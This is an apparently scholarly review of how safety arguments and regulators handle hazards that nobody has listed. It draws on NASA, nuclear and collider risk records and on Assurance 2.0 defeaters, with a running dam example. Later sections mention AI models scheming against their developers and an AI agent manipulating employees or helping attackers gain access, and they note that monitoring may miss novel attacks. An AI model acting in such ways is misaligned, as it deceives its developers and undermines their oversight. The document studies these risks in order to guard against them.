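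A regulator has the same difficulty with past hazards. The Wi-Fi attack could be evidence against other wireless standards, against all cryptographic protocols, or against any system that joins two separately verified parts. She has to choose a reference class of past inquiries, and the rules for choosing among classes of systems don't settle this choice any better.

People may also search better now. Ruhmkorff cites Ludwig Fahrbach's argument that science since 1950 is so distinctive that earlier failures are a poor guide to it. Hazard analysts could make a similar argument, because their incident databases and checklists include many past surprises. Someone analysing a new protocol today would presumably ask what happens if a message arrives twice. But such checklists help least with new kinds of system, and modern verification tools did not prevent the gap that Spectre exposed.

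A better way to use history may be to look for features that past failures shared. John Ioannidis did this for medical research, where later studies are more likely to contradict results with features such as small samples or non-randomized trials. Ruhmkorff considers this approach promising for unconceived theories, but says that Stanford has not identified any such features apart from the scientists being human. For hazard lists, plausible candidates are time pressure, new technology and a lack of variety among the people searching.

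Ruhmkorff also describes what would count as evidence against unconceived alternatives. Theories would stay stable for a very long time while people tried hard to replace them, and there would be reasons to think a rival would have come up if one existed, such as funding for unpopular views. This evidence could take generations to accumulate, so today's scientists may not live to see it. Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that until then they may be optimistic or pessimistic about their theories, partly because some scientists work better when they believe what they are working on. That is a weak reason for a regulator to be optimistic, because a regulator's mistakes can kill other people.

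### When a court should suspect a missing explanation

Judges and jurors in criminal trials usually compare a few accounts of what happened, and the true account may not be among them. In *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, Jellema (2022) argues that they should not convict if they have good reason to think the defendant is innocent in some plausible account that nobody has thought of. Without such a reason, they may treat the accounts they have as complete, and the bare possibility that something else happened is not enough for an acquittal.

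Whether investigators have good reason to believe that no plausible explanation is missing depends on how well they searched for alternatives, how well the existing accounts explain the facts, how good the evidence is and how difficult the case is. In Jellema's example, a lazy, biased detective arrives at a jewellery shop where the employees are holding the robber. The robber confesses, and a camera has recorded everything. Meanwhile, a careful, open-minded detective is investigating a murder with conflicting witnesses and many leads. Only the lazy detective can reasonably believe that no plausible explanation is missing.

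The time needed to list a system's hazards depends on the system. An afternoon may be enough for a simple thermostat, but two years may be too short for a self-driving car. A regulator who considers only how hard the analysts worked will therefore trust some lists too much. She should also look for incidents that none of the listed hazards explains well.

Jellema's standard is too lenient for most safety limits, because trials tolerate more doubt than those limits allow. Proposed thresholds for proof beyond reasonable doubt include 90%, 95% and 99%. A jury could ignore a 1% chance that the true account is missing, but a regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁴ could not. She needs positive evidence that her list of hazards is complete, not just a lack of reasons to suspect a gap.

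### Searches that find nothing

Developers often offer such evidence by reporting a search that found no more hazards. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger analyse the scientific version of this reasoning in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014). For example, particle physicists had been confident of the Higgs mechanism since the 1980s, long before an experiment could confirm it, because nobody had found another theory that could account for the data.

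Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search for alternatives can support a theory. Let Y be the unknown number of adequate alternatives. They assume that the search result bears on the theory only through Y, and that the difficulty of the search is independent of Y. As Y increases, neither the chance that the search fails nor the chance that the existing theory is right (consistent with all past and future observations) may increase. There must also be at least two possible values of Y for which both chances differ.

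For a search of given difficulty, write tᵢ for the chance that the theory is right if Y = i, and fᵢ for the chance that the search fails. The support that a failed search gives the theory is then a weighted sum, over all pairs of values i and k, of

(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ).

Having fewer alternatives never lowers either chance, so the two differences never have opposite signs. No term is therefore negative, and at least one is positive. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain that there are.

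In the safety version, Y is the number of serious hazards missing from the list. As with research that exposes no false assumption, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose the regulator starts with a 1% probability that there is one:

| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability of a missing hazard after a failed search |
|---|---|
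| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

To reach 10⁻⁴, she needs a search that would find 99 out of 100 such hazards.

A search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people searching. Suppose a team is equally likely to be good or bad at finding a certain type of hazard. A good team has a 90% chance of finding it in each search, and a bad team has a 10% chance. If the initial probability of such a hazard is 10%, one failed search lowers it to 5.3%, but ten failed searches lower it only to 1.9%, because a bad team has a 35% chance of missing the hazard every time. An assessor who treated the searches as independent, each with a 50% chance of success, would calculate about 0.01% after ten failures.

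If the regulator already expects a missing hazard, a search that finds nothing is mainly evidence that the team is bad at finding it. Suppose the regulator starts with a 90% probability that there is a missing hazard and a 50% probability that the team is bad at finding it. One failed search lowers the first probability only to 82% but raises the second to 83%.

Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the starting probabilities on the record of similar theories in the same research programme. If many of those theories made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the new theory. The regulator could likewise start from the number of hazards discovered late in similar systems, but she would have to decide which systems are similar.

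### Learning from one's own surprises

People can also draw conclusions from their own past surprises. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, show that the standard logical model of belief does not allow this. In that model, a person believes a statement if it is true in every course of events she considers possible. Those courses of events contain only things she is aware of, so "there is something I am unaware of" is false in all of them, and she can never believe it, however often she has been surprised.

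Grant and Quiggin therefore add inductive reasoning to the model. Past experience supports a statement if the person believes it was once true and does not believe it was ever false. Anyone who has learned of a new possibility knows that she was once unaware of something. She has no reason to believe that she was ever aware of everything, so her experience supports the statement that she is unaware of something now. Other people's oversights also support it, because if she can see that everyone else has missed something, she probably has too.

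In their example, the potential buyer of a firm knows that an innovation might raise its value, and the owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce it. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, so both expect to profit from a sale at the current value. But a buyer who realizes that the owner has overlooked something may suspect that the owner also knows something the buyer doesn't. That suspicion could be a good reason to refuse the deal, even if the buyer has no idea that the danger is a lawsuit.

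A regulator who finds hazards that the developer missed can suspect that she has missed some too. But she can't calculate a probability this way, because under Grant and Quiggin's definition, one surprise supports that suspicion as much as fifty do, and a century without surprises doesn't weaken it.

They use the conclusion to justify practical rules instead. One rule is to avoid actions that experience suggests will have unforeseen bad consequences. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013) interprets the Precautionary Principle, which is controversial in environmental policy, as a rule of this kind. Another rule lets people assume they have thought of everything relevant if the rest of the problem is simple enough. This might cover a reactor shutdown routine but presumably not a self-driving car. People base the limit on complexity on experience with similar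 problems, and only someone who knows more than they do can judge whether the limit was a good one.

### NASA's allowance

NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew, so it has to estimate that probability. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, propose adding an allowance to the calculated risk. They point out that engineers routinely hold reserves for cost and weight but not for the probability of an accident.

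The Space Shuttle provides their most detailed evidence. Estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight varied widely:

| Estimate | Basis | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Limited risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model, without integrating its parts | 1 in 234 |
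| 2003–2010 | Full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hindsight, for the first flight | Full model, with the lessons of both fatal accidents | 1 in 12 |

The hindsight figure comes from an earlier study that used the latest risk model to estimate the risk at each past launch. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the calculation without the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before the 25th flight, on which NASA lost Challenger, the estimated risk with those lessons was about five times the estimate without them. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about three.

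The risk sometimes rose. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, as a workplace safety directive required, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk went up by about 80%. So the safe flights before that change were a poor guide to the flights after it.

Other rockets also failed more often at first. In a sample of launch systems from 1957 to 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues used the decline in failure rates over time to separate known risks from the rest. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, initially had about ten times the risk that known causes accounted for. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas. It was about one for Delta, apparently because Delta was based on the earlier Thor rocket, whose early failures had already exposed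 many of the problems.

The record of nuclear power is similar. A 1975 study put the chance of a core melt in an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a total of 15,080 years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per year, or four times the prediction. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate for that period was ten times the prediction.

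Benjamin and colleagues turn these records into a guideline that sets the allowance as a multiple of the known risk. The multiple is about 1 for a new system that a safety-minded organization builds with familiar technology and little time pressure. It rises to about 4 for a system built with new technology, under significant time pressure, by an organization with hierarchical management and at least as much concern for cost as for safety. In extreme cases it can be as much as 9. It falls to zero after at least 125 flights or other operating cycles, if the risk has levelled off. With a multiple of 4, a system with a total risk limit of 1 in 1,000 needs a known risk below 1 in 5,000.

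The guideline relates past surprises to features of the projects, the approach Ruhmkorff found promising. But most of its levels are based on only one or two programmes. They also involve some judgement, since the guideline sets the lowest allowance for a new system at 1 and cites Delta, although Delta's record suggests zero.

The allowance also covers more than unconceived hazards. NASA knew before the Challenger accident that the booster rockets' O-ring seals could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both as underappreciated risks. No fatal Shuttle accident came from a hazard that nobody had thought of. The reactor record is harder to classify. The 1975 study left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, and risk analyses at the time of Chernobyl did not cover actions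 like those the operators took. Neither omission means that nobody had thought of these hazards.

Using a multiple is a particular problem for verified systems. Benjamin and colleagues justify it by arguing that measures against a known risk often protect against others too. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began photographing the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this reasoning fails for very narrow measures, and a proof is about as narrow as a safety measure can be. If a proof reduces the calculated risk from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, an allowance of 4 times that risk falls from 4 × 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻⁹, even though the danger from missing hazards is unchanged. An assessor could apply the multiple to the risk before verification, but NASA's data do not show whether that would be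 accurate.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

One way around this problem is to add a separate term for a mistaken analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

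A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

For a verified system, A could be the event that the specification is right. The proof makes the first term very small, so nearly all the risk from the software comes from the second term, as in Rushby's split between perfect and imperfect programs.

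Ord and colleagues start their estimate of the chance of a flaw with the rate at which journals retract papers. One study found 6.3 retractions per 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also consider calculation errors. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think a rate of 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for a simple calculation in a risk assessment.

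Flaws can also come from errors in models. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Physicists can also be missing a whole part of the theory. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside.

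Ord and colleagues apply their method to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or turn the Earth into "strange matter". One analysis put the risk of a strange-matter disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

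That analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It belonged to a family of arguments that such collisions must be safe because the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived constant bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original figure. The case suggests that flaws are fairly common even in important safety arguments, but also that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

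Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A), the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, the hardest term to estimate. The difficulty is much the same as in estimating the probability of a test result given the catch-all. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Since the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the product of P(not A) and P(X | not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

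Independent arguments can reduce the risk from a flaw in any one of them. A 2008 safety analysis of the collider contained three arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those created by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Disaster would require all three to fail. A developer could similarly support a proof with a simple backup device whose safety doesn't depend on the same specification.

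In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), the legal scholar Eric Johnson calls the chance of a flawed analysis "unquantifiable". He recommends that courts look for defective theory, faulty work, credulity, conflicts of interest and fraud. These are useful warning signs, but even a very rough estimate of that chance is sometimes enough to show that a stated risk is far too low. In an earlier chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk would still be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

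Rough numbers are less helpful when the result is close to a limit. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a thousand, the raw retraction rate adds about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk, and the adjusted rates add between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that error rates differ between fields and may be lower in the hard sciences. Biomedical papers are an odd reference class for a physics report and an even odder one for a formal specification. The record of specification errors is a closer reference class, but estimates based on it ranged from 8% to 100% for a single new library.

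### One system, several histories

Suppose a developer calculates that the listed hazards of a new system will cause an accident with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the legal limit is 10⁻⁴. The regulator wants to multiply the developer's figure by the ratio of actual to estimated risk in some past project. The records that Benjamin and colleagues collected give her several choices:

| Past record | Actual risk divided by estimate | Adjusted risk of the new system |
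|---|---|---|
| Early Delta rockets | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shuttle's first flight, 1983 estimate | 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reactors up to 2012 | 4 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shuttle before its 25th flight | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Reactors, first 4,000 reactor-years | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shuttle's first flight, 1982 estimate | 83 to 830 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 1.7 × 10⁻² |

The system meets the limit if she uses Delta or the full reactor record, but exceeds it if she uses Soyuz or the early reactors. Reichenbach's rule doesn't help much, because a single project is hardly a class with reliable statistics.

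Even after choosing a project, she has to decide which period and which estimate to use, and how to count accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident but mention three core melts there. Counting each melt separately would raise the reactor ratio from 4 to nearly 7. The 1975 study was also about American reactors, while Chernobyl was in the Soviet Union and Fukushima is in Japan.

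The regulator can reasonably exclude the 1982 Shuttle estimate if the developer has used a full risk model, because that estimate was based on engineering judgement and Benjamin and colleagues intend their multiples only for full risk models. She can also ask whether the new system is more like Delta, which had a familiar design, or Soyuz, whose development was rushed. That would still leave her with a range of about ten.

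Problems also come to light sooner in rockets than in verified software. Benjamin and colleagues found that a launch system's total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, because a failed launch is obvious and engineers then fix the cause. The gap in the Wi-Fi handshake's specification survived years of everyday use. NASA's allowance can fall to zero after 125 uninterrupted runs, but that many runs of verified software would be very weak evidence that its specification is complete.

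## What should a safety argument say about hazards nobody has named?

A new system's safety case has to address hazards that the developer may have failed to list. Suppose a company has verified the software that opens and closes a dam's flood gates. It lists twelve hazards, such as a gate opening without a command, a gate jamming in a flood or a sensor misreading the water level. It calculates that the combined probability of an accident from these hazards is 10⁻⁶ per year, below the regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴.

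The list omits a hazard that nobody has noticed. A second dam upstream runs the same software, and in a bad enough storm both controllers would follow their specifications exactly and release water within minutes of each other. A town downstream could cope with either release but not with both.

### A claim with a condition attached

The company could write, "If the hazard list is complete, the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁶ per year." This is true despite the second dam, because it applies only if the list is complete, and the list isn't. The company can also say it without giving a figure for unlisted hazards. The developers of seL4 similarly publish the assumptions behind their proofs.

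But all the regulator can derive from the claim is

P(accident) ≤ 10⁻⁶ + P(list is incomplete).

Unless she knows how dangerous a missing hazard would be, she can license the controller only if the probability that the list omits one is below about 10⁻⁴. The conditional claim leaves her to estimate that probability, although the company knows far more than she does about how it drew up the list.

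Regulators sometimes question the condition. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that Finland's nuclear safety authority said the scenario methods used for a proposed waste repository at Olkiluoto may partly lack "comprehensiveness".

The company can make the condition more useful by replacing "the list is complete" with assumptions that somebody can check, some of which can cover hazards nobody has named. For example, the company might assume that the river below the dam never rises faster than a metre an hour for other reasons. A release from the second dam would break that assumption, and an operator watching a river gauge could notice without having thought about a second dam.

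### A thirteenth entry

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences, and extended the definition to deal with completeness. The company has twelve scenarios. It could add a thirteenth, "anything else", with its own probability r:

P(accident) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + r

If the company sets r at 10⁻² per year, the other twelve entries hardly matter:

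| | Listed hazards | Anything else | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.0001% |
| Listed hazards ten times less likely | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 1.00001% |
| Listed hazards eliminated | 0 | 10⁻² | 1% |
| Remainder halved | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.5001% |

The total is 100 times the legal limit, and the twelve listed hazards account for only about one part in 10,000 of it. If the argument left out the thirteenth entry, making those twelve hazards ten times less likely would look like a tenfold improvement in safety. The entry shows that the company should spend its next month looking for other hazards instead.

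The company also has to say what the 10⁻² measures. In the table, it is the probability of an accident each year. It could instead be the probability that the list lacks a serious hazard. The company must then multiply it by the probability that such a hazard causes an accident in a given year. If that second probability is also 10⁻², the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, just over the limit. If it is 10⁻³, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the controller passes.

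An annual rate can be checked against experience. If r is 10⁻² at each of 100 dams, unlisted hazards should cause about one accident a year among them. If the dams fail independently, the probability of three years without such an accident is about 5%, so after three such years a critic could fairly say that 10⁻² was too high. But by the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 dam-years without an accident.

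The first twelve entries do not determine r. An allowance of four times the known risk, like the one proposed for NASA, would be only 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the controller would easily pass.

### Completeness as a claim that others can attack

The company could also argue that its list is complete instead of giving a figure. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Rushby and Robin Bloomfield describe a method for writing safety cases. Developers explain in ordinary language why a system is safe, make the reasoning as rigorous as they can, and then search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the reasoning.

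Even if all twelve hazards are under control, the company can conclude that the dam is safe only if no other hazard matters. Rigour helps because it makes the company state this completeness claim, which it then has to support with evidence, such as who took part in the search for hazards and which past incidents they studied.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, for instance that a gate opened by itself during a trial. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the sensor tests may have used clean water when the river carries silt. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference. "Nobody asked the operators of other dams on the river" is an undercutting defeater because it casts doubt on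 the inference that the dam is safe because twelve hazards are controlled.

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people find such doubts and eliminate them. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether answering a doubt adds confidence or only restores the confidence people had before they thought of it. If it adds confidence, a company could raise trust in its list by inventing weak objections and answering them.

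Under Assurance 2.0, a claim challenged by a defeater (a doubt about the claim) counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until the developers refute the defeater, fix the problem or accept the remaining risk. This rule works well for the question about other dams, which one telephone call could settle.

It works less well for a doubt that nobody can settle. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven categories. One of these, uncertainty, includes "ontological" defeaters, which are factors that nobody has identified or anticipated. In the paper's example, "an unforeseen phenomenon" makes a drone misidentify the obstacles it is supposed to avoid. The same objection applies to every safety case, and no evidence could refute it. The paper's category for missing requirements is easier to act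 on because each entry has to name what is missing.

Gohar and colleagues built the taxonomy from six safety arguments and tried it on one case of their own, for a system that authorizes drone flights. They left user studies to later work, so nobody yet knows whether the categories help reviewers find more. They also warn that fixed categories could discourage people from looking for anything new.

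Since an ontological defeater can't be refuted, the only option is to accept it as a "residual doubt", and Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk first. Barrett and Fox's team ran into this problem when applying the method to a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The case had to show that a model posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, including new kinds of attack. The model's developers could not test for attacks nobody had invented, so the case relied on detecting them after release and taking the model offline within seven days. But monitoring may miss an attack of an unknown kind. To accept that doubt, the developers would have to assess the risk from attacks they can't describe, which is the estimate the method was supposed to avoid.

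As one response, Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience. The dam company could fit a mechanical stop that limits how fast any gate can open, and sirens that sound whenever the river rises quickly. These would reduce the harm from many causes, whether or not anyone has listed them.

### Is an invented number better than none?

Assurance 2.0 allows people to attach probabilities to claims. These probabilities express confidence in the argument, which is different from the risk of an accident. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is wrong one time in 20. The forecast is "sunny", and the confidence in it is 95%.

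The simplest method adds up the doubts about each part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards among the sources of doubt, and uses defeaters to calculate an additional doubt, d, in a claim. If the company has a doubt of 0.5% about each of its twelve hazards and sets d at 1% for the claim that the list is complete, the total doubt is at most 7%.

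Such sums quickly become discouraging. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a small, seven-element fragment of the cyberattack case required about 99.3% confidence in each element. When they used their initial illustrative figures of 60% to 90%, the method gave a confidence of zero.

They tested one way of getting the figures. Fifty copies of a small language model, playing 40 expert roles, forecast 100 events whose outcomes were known but came after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then assigned probabilities to eight defeaters to the cyberattack case, seven of them between 62% and 73%. Somebody had already named all eight, so the test is weak evidence of how well such a panel would judge completeness.

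Many engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that the proposed methods can give implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrate the methods with examples instead of testing them.

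For hazards nobody has named, the objections are stronger. People are poor at estimating "everything else", and calculation can't make an invented input more accurate. An invented 10⁻² may look as well founded as a carefully derived 10⁻⁶ written beside it. Gohar and colleagues list "pseudo-precision" as a defeater in its own right. A company that knows the limit is 10⁻⁴ also has a reason to choose a remainder just below it, such as 9 × 10⁻⁵.

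The main argument for giving a number is that people who refuse to give one often act as if the probability were zero. A reader who sees 10⁻⁶ and a paragraph about unforeseen events will probably remember 10⁻⁶. If the company writes 9 × 10⁻⁵, a critic can ask where the figure came from, compare it with the record of other dams and demand a new one after an accident, all of which is hard to do if the company writes only that "some risks remain unpredictable".

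A written doubt can be just as uninformative. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of dangerous scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. It named several defeaters but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. It recommends assessing, communicating and accepting every remaining doubt.

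*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows how a safety argument can address unnamed hazards without estimating their probability. It applies several checking methods to recorded runs of AI agents. In 49 runs, none of the methods found a failure, but the paper does not count those runs as safe, because each method checks only for the failures it targets. It also specifies that an independent audit or a check for something not yet targeted would reduce the doubt.

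The same test seems fair for a number, so a remainder of 10⁻² is worth stating if the company also states what would make it raise or lower the figure. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against relying on the absolute values their method produces and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument.

### Treating the list as unfinished

The company could instead accept that the list is incomplete and commit to extending it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes frontier AI safety cases for neglecting this. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a hazard log when they start the design and keep it until they retire the system. AI safety cases tend to concentrate on the moment of release, and their argument is that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions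 made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

They also find it unclear which hazards an AI developer should look for. Some authors count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Badly specified goals are a known hazard, but under this definition they may not count until they cause harm on that scale. A dam company that listed only floods above a certain size could miss the smaller ones that would have warned it about the second dam.

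Feakins and colleagues recommend that a named person or organization take responsibility for each remaining risk. They offer a worked diagram but no test. In the diagram, they support the claim "does not lead to catastrophic impact" by examining two hazards, deceptive AI behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. A real case built on it would still need a claim that the list of hazards is complete.

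Outsiders can check whether a developer looks for unknown hazards at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their procedures for finding unknown risks, and gives one company 0% because its framework mentions no way of looking for new kinds of risk before release. A company earns credit for having a procedure, whether or not the procedure finds anything.

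*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for both finding hazards and quantifying them. It is based on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Under the proposal, one group would write similarly detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would then add the results to its estimate of the total risk, publish them and commission the next story.

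In the dam example, someone writing a story might think of the second dam while working out where the water in a storm comes from. Suppose the underwriters estimate that a double release has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per year and would cost £200 million, which gives an expected loss of £2,000 per year. If an analyst who doesn't write stories has a 30% chance of thinking of the double release, that analyst's estimate of the expected loss will be too low by an average of £1,400 per year.

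Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model of this kind. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which is a strong assumption about events that have never happened. It also divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined, and the published estimate covers only the first two groups. Each story moves one catastrophe out of the third group but doesn't show how many are left. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have written many stories may become overconfident about the rest.

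Surprises in operation provide some evidence about what is left. Suppose the regulator counts every event at a dam that none of the listed hazards explains, including harmless ones. She initially expects one such surprise in ten dam-years and thinks one in ten would cause an accident, which gives the remainder of 10⁻² used above. If she gives her initial guess the weight of ten dam-years of experience, then after t dam-years and k surprises she can estimate the rate of surprises as (1 + k)/(10 + t). After 50 dam-years, the results are:

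| Surprises in 50 dam-years | Estimated surprises per dam-year | Chance of an accident from an unlisted hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.8% |

Unlike a fixed reserve, this estimate for the hazards still missing rises with each surprise. She should probably count only new kinds of surprise, since the company will have dealt with the old ones. Even with no surprises, the estimate after 50 dam-years is 17 times the limit, and it would take about 1,000 dam-years without a surprise to bring it down to 10⁻⁴. Every row depends on the guess that one surprise in ten is serious, and harmless surprises do little to test that guess.

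The count also depends on people reporting what they see. An operator who blames an unexpectedly high river on heavy rain won't report a surprise, so the second dam stays off the list.

### What the person deciding understands

Even if a safety case records all of this, the person who approves the system may not know how much depends on the completeness claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is becoming more likely because of time pressure and because AI can generate documents that look coherent without anybody understanding them. It proposes that decision-makers write a statement of what they understand, including a register of what they don't. For each item in the register, they record whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on it.

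A minister approving the dam might only partly understand why the company thinks twelve hazards are enough. Since her decision depends on that reasoning, she would have to find out more, explain why she trusts somebody else's judgement, or put off the decision. If she didn't understand how a particular sensor test worked but needed only its result, she could record that and move on.

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The method includes comparing the safety case with outside sources and treating any surprising difference as a possible defeater. When the team compared their safety case with a report on the risks from human insiders, they noticed they had not considered whether the AI might manipulate employees, improve the skills of a malicious one or help an outsider get access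 to the company's systems. They didn't have time to follow up on these hazards.

The trial's register lists as unresolved both the completeness of one breakdown of the argument and a top-level claim of 1 in 10,000. One participant also recorded a worry that any evaluation might be inadequate if "our collective imagination has failed". The team designed tests of whether decision-makers understood the case but did not run them, so the trial gives no evidence that the method leads to better decisions.

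It did change the question the team was deciding. They could not justify letting the company use the agent as first planned, so they asked only whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. The dam regulator could also narrow its decision, by licensing the controller at one dam on condition that an engineer confirms every release. The engineer would at least have a chance to notice that the river was already high.
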